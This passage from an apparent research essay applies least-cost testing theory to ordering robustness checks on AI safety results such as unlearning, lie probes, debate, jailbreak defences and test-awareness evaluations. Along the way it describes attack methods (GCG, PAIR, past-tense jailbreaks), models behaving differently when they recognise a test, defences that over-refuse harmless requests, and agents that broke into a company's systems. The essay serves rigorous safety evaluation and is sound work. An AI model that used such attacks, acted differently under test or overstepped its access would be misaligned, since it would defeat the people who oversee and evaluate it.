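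Factory inspectors face a similar choice. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar) considers a manufactured item that has to pass several tests, each with its own cost and chance of failing the item. Inspection stops at the first failure, and the inspectors want the order that costs least on average.

An author is in the same position if one failed check is enough reason to go back and fix the method. Suppose check 1 costs c₁ and breaks the result with probability q₁, while check 2 costs c₂ and breaks it with probability q₂. The author always pays for the first check, and pays for the second only if the result survives. The expected costs are

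check 1 first: c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂

check 2 first: c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁

Moving check 2 ahead of check 1 changes the expected cost by q₁c₂ − q₂c₁. This is an increase when q₁/c₁ is greater than q₂/c₂, so the check with the higher ratio of failure probability to cost should go first.

The same argument works for a longer list if the checks are independent, meaning that surviving one doesn't change a result's chance of surviving another. Swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't affect what the author spends on the others, because the author has already run the earlier ones and will run the later ones only if the result survives both. Each swap of neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore saves money, and the author can keep swapping until the checks are in descending order of q/c. Ünlüyurt's (2025) review, *Sequential testing problem*, gives the equivalent rule of running checks in increasing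 order of cost divided by failure probability.

In an invented example, check A breaks 90% of results and costs 10 days of work, while check B breaks 50% and costs 2 days:

A first: 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.2 days

B first: 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days

B should go first even though A breaks far more results. A would have to cost less than 3.6 days to deserve first place.

The same formula can be applied to the break rates from the seven groups of studies. Attacks damaged 97% of methods and distribution shift damaged 48%, so authors should run an attack before a shifted test set only if the attack costs less than about twice as much. The illustrative correction for selection lowers these rates to 79% and 9%, and the attack could then cost more than eight times as much and still go first. The order therefore depends on failure probabilities that nobody knows well, though authors will often know the costs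 much better.

The ratio can also help an author who knows that a method has failed but not why. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) proves a similar rule for a system with exactly one faulty component. The search with the lowest cost starts with the component that has the lowest ratio of testing cost to probability of being faulty.

### Checks that can stop early

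These calculations assume that a check reveals a failure only when it finishes. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning uncertain projects, shows how much this assumption matters, using a project that requires two tasks. The easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and the hard task takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures show only at the end of a task, doing the easy task first takes 246 minutes on average and doing the hard task first takes 252.

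If a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment during a task, the better order is by failure rate:

failure rate = −ln(1 − q) / c

This gives about 0.0035 failures a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task should now go first.

In many attacks, the attacker can stop at the first success. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues used on agent defences often succeeded early. An attack with a limit of 800 queries may therefore need only a small fraction of them against a weak defence, which is a reason to run it earlier than the limit suggests.

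The essay's author admits that the numbers are made up and that nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely. The author sorts tasks into rough groups by how likely they are to succeed, and recommends quickly testing whether each part of a project will work before finishing any of them. For an alignment experiment, this could mean attacking one small model for an hour before attacking all the models for a week.

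### An order for each kind of result

The following order relies on rough judgments of cost and failure probability, drawn from the earlier cases.

| Result | First check | Second check | Third check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Free-form questions | Short relearning run | Fine-tuning on unrelated text |
| Probes | Confounder test | Shifted test set | Red teaming |
| Debate | Does the critic evaluate solutions better than the judge? | Does the judge verify the critic's claims? | Training the debaters to win |
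| Defences | Short adaptive attack | Human attackers | Automated attack with a large budget |
| Behavioural tests | Matched versions with and without test cues | Tests that resemble real use more closely | Steering test awareness |
| Weak-to-strong training | Student's accuracy before training | Labels on unfamiliar data | Using the student to train another model |

For unlearning, the first check should be to ask the model free-form questions, because this requires no further training and can expose two problems. The model may still answer questions on the removed subject correctly, and it may no longer write properly when asked about other subjects.

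A relearning run comes second because a few training steps are often enough to bring knowledge back. In the study by Fan and colleagues, fine-tuning on unrelated text took longer and brought back less, but it is still worth running because any knowledge that returns can't have come from the new text. Asking an unlearned model to correct its own answers might take less compute than any training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests this on the same kind of hazardous-knowledge questions.

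For probes, the confounder test needs only a few dozen prompts in which the target and the suspected confounder imply opposite labels. Correct answers in the wrong format fooled most of the lie probes on Llama. A shifted test set takes longer to build, but the probe can score it in minutes. Goyal and colleagues trained lie probes on one kind of lie and tested them on others. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new kinds. Adding examples of the familiar kind usually made performance on new kinds slightly worse, so a larger training set can't replace a shifted test set.

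Red teaming would probably break more probes than either of these checks. It comes third because it needs skilled people or a lot of computation, and there is little point in attacking a probe that already fails on ordinary text.

An author studying debate can check both of the conditions Elasky and colleagues identified without training anything. To check the first, the author scores the critic and the judge separately on problems with known answers. To check the second, someone reads a sample of the judge's reasoning and notes whether the judge worked through the critic's claims or just repeated them. Training debaters to win takes much more compute, but prompted debates can't show whether a critic would learn to bluff.

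The case for starting with an attack is clearest for papers that propose defences. A fixed set of old attacks takes fewer resources than an adaptive attack, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure. Adaptive attacks also vary greatly in how much computation they need. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives figures per harmful prompt for two well-known methods. GCG takes 256,000 runs of the model at its default settings. PAIR takes up to 60 answers each from the target, the attacking model and the judge, or about 60,000 runs before judging. Authors should first adapt the kind that needs less computation. They should then have people attack the defence, because people did better than the automated search in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

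Researchers who propose a defence should also report how often the defended model refuses harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues point out that measuring this takes only one answer per prompt. A high refusal rate could show that the defence stops attacks by making the model useless, though it wouldn't disprove the claim that the defence stops them.

For behavioural tests, the author can run the same scenario with and without a line revealing that it is a test. A third version should add a line about the situation that is unrelated to testing, because the results of Nayan and colleagues suggest that any added line may make the model more careful. If behaviour changes only with the test cue, the published score probably depends on test awareness. If it doesn't change, the model may have recognized the test without the cue, so the author should next make the scenario more like real use. Steering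 comes last because it requires access to the model's activations and a comparison with random directions.

In weak-to-strong training, measuring the student's accuracy before training takes almost no effort, and it can show that most of the apparent recovery was there from the start. Testing labels on unfamiliar data requires a new training run. Using the student as a reward model for another model would take the most resources, but it would provide the adversarial test that this literature lacks.

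### Checking the measurement before the method

Authors also need to know that a check would detect a failure correctly. Ünlüyurt describes "precedence constraints", which require some tests to come before others whatever their ratios. Checking the automated judge should usually be one of these earlier tests, because a faulty judge can hide a method's failure or make a sound method look broken.

Repeated attacks make the problem worse, since every attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful. An attacker with 60 independent attempts would appear to succeed about 70% of the time even if the model never gave a harmful answer:

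1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that their results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. They recommend that anyone publishing a new attack or defence check about 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

They also found that routine choices can change the result. The same attack on the same Llama model succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time under five reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as prompt format and weight precision. Small test sets add uncertainty. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. A check that moves a result by less than this margin hasn't clearly overturned it.

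### Where the ordering rule fails

Independence is the least realistic assumption, but the proof for two checks doesn't depend on it. The author runs the second check only if the result passes the first, and the chance of passing the first is the same however the two checks are related. With three or more checks, correlation can change the best order.

In an invented example, a relearning run breaks 60% of unlearning methods and costs 2 days. A second relearning run, with different settings, breaks exactly the same methods and costs 2.5 days. Fine-tuning on unrelated text breaks 40% independently and costs 4 days. The rule puts the second relearning run in second place, but that run can't find anything that the first one missed:

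| Order | Expected cost in days |
|---|---|
| Relearning, second relearning, unrelated text | 4.6 |
| Relearning, unrelated text, second relearning | 4.2 |
| Relearning, unrelated text | 3.6 |

Real checks can overlap in this way. Fan and colleagues found that prompt attacks gave results more like those of relearning than those of unrelated fine-tuning. An author who has run a relearning attack may therefore learn more from unrelated fine-tuning than from a prompt search. The two conditions for debate failed together, so they may also be correlated.

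Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) proves a similar hardness result for more general problems, where the verdict can be any logical combination of the test results. This hardly matters to an author with six checks, because a computer can compare all 720 orders. The lack of data matters more. Few studies run several checks on the same methods, so little is known about which failures tend to occur together.

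Checks may also cost less when run together, a case that *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) studies. For example, two fine-tuning attacks can use the same code and machines, so running both at once may be cheaper than waiting for the first to finish.

High-stakes uses are another exception. The rule minimizes the work needed to find one weakness in a method, but a company that plans to rely on the method needs to know about all of them. It should run every check, even after the method fails one, so the order affects only how soon it learns of each failure. The rule also treats all failures as equally serious, although a filter that lets through instructions for a weapon is worse than one that lets through an insult.

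A method that passes every check may still be unsafe, because an attack can fail through lack of skill or time. Researchers have extended the theory to such imperfect tests. In one version that Ünlüyurt describes, testing continues until the chance of a wrong conclusion falls below a set limit or there is nothing left to test. But nobody can calculate that chance with much confidence for attacks on language models.

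Some claims are narrow on purpose. If a paper claims only that a probe detects lies a model was prompted to tell, testing the probe on other kinds of lie has zero probability of overturning that claim, so the rule would put the test last. The test would still be useful to someone deciding whether to use the probe.

### Proposals for research norms

In July 2026, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a code of eight principles, including full reporting, independent verification and red teaming. How much of the code applies depends on the claim:

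| Type of claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploratory work | Label conjectures, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Findings that steer research | An analysis plan, full reporting of failures, materials for replication |
| Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Independent replication or adversarial verification, a red-team report |
| Claims that justify deployment or policy | All eight principles |

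A claim that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge, or that a probe detects deception, seems to belong in the third row. Navaie specifies how much checking such a claim needs but not which check to run first, so an author could follow both the code and the ordering rule.

Navaie also examined ten alignment papers as a pilot. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red teaming or robustness. The other six, which covered training from human feedback or interpretability, reported no such results. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks extends to 28%. Still, the pilot suggests that authors who don't study attacks often leave out worst-case or adversarial tests, the kind of check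 that has broken the most methods.

To pay for more checks, Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent claims. Navaie also proposes choosing some of the more consequential claims by lottery for independent verification, mainly to stop authors from avoiding scrutiny. The lottery would also help with the ordering rule by showing how often an ordinary method fails, since today's break rates come from methods that someone chose to attack.

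Schwinn and colleagues want to simplify the checks themselves. They suggest, for example, training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The attacker's goal is then unambiguous, no judge is needed, and a successful input is known to exist. A failed attack would therefore reveal a weakness in the attack method, whereas a failed jailbreak can mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker was weak.

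Schwinn and colleagues see a need for tests that take less computation and effort, because outsiders may not keep finding authors' mistakes. Adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published defences for earlier kinds of model, but attacking language models is so demanding that the researchers doubt this will happen again. If they are right, authors will have to do more of the testing themselves.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tests could widen the gap between research and real threats. People found by hand that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models, and automated attacks hadn't revealed this. A test with a hidden key would leave out such tricks, so it would drop another assumption. Such a test seems better suited to comparing attack methods than to showing that a defence is ready for use.

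The effort a check takes also depends on who runs it. Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model, more data and more computation. For lie detection, access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to one layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations, while a probe without it scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, data and computation mattered more than access.

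An outside auditor might do nearly as well with access to one layer as with access to the whole model, and a company could grant that more easily. Auditors often get much less. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. Developers already have the access outsiders lack, so they can run checks such as steering far more easily.

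### Would these demands stop useful early work?

Requiring every check could make alignment research too expensive for small teams and leave some good ideas untested. Beyer and colleagues mostly argue for more rigorous evaluation, but they take this objection seriously. Small experiments let researchers try ideas quickly and can be convincing when the effect is large. One study used only 50 harmful requests to show that attacks adapted to each model could succeed nearly every time. Navaie also worries that strict requirements might discourage exploratory research, and says that only a comparison of work done with and without the code could show whether they do.

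An author can avoid most of this burden by stating the conditions under which a result holds. Navaie suggests writing "This holds under A, B, C" and warning that uncertainty grows quickly beyond those conditions. An early paper on a lie probe could say that it works on prompted lies in short conversations with one model, and that nobody has yet tried to evade it. The author could publish that without a red team, and another team would know what to test next.

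When authors skip checks, someone else has to run them before anyone relies on the method. Beyer and colleagues describe a similar problem with authors who save computation by testing on their own small selection of prompts. Other researchers then have to rerun earlier methods on the same selection to make a fair comparison, so the field as a whole uses more computation. Skipping the easiest checks, such as scoring free-form answers or measuring a student before training, is therefore hard to excuse even in early work.

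Stated conditions also have to be specific and easy to find. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot already discussed their limitations in substance, so the field doesn't lack general warnings near the end of papers. Readers learn the condition along with the result when the title or abstract refers to detecting "prompted lies in short conversations" rather than "deception".
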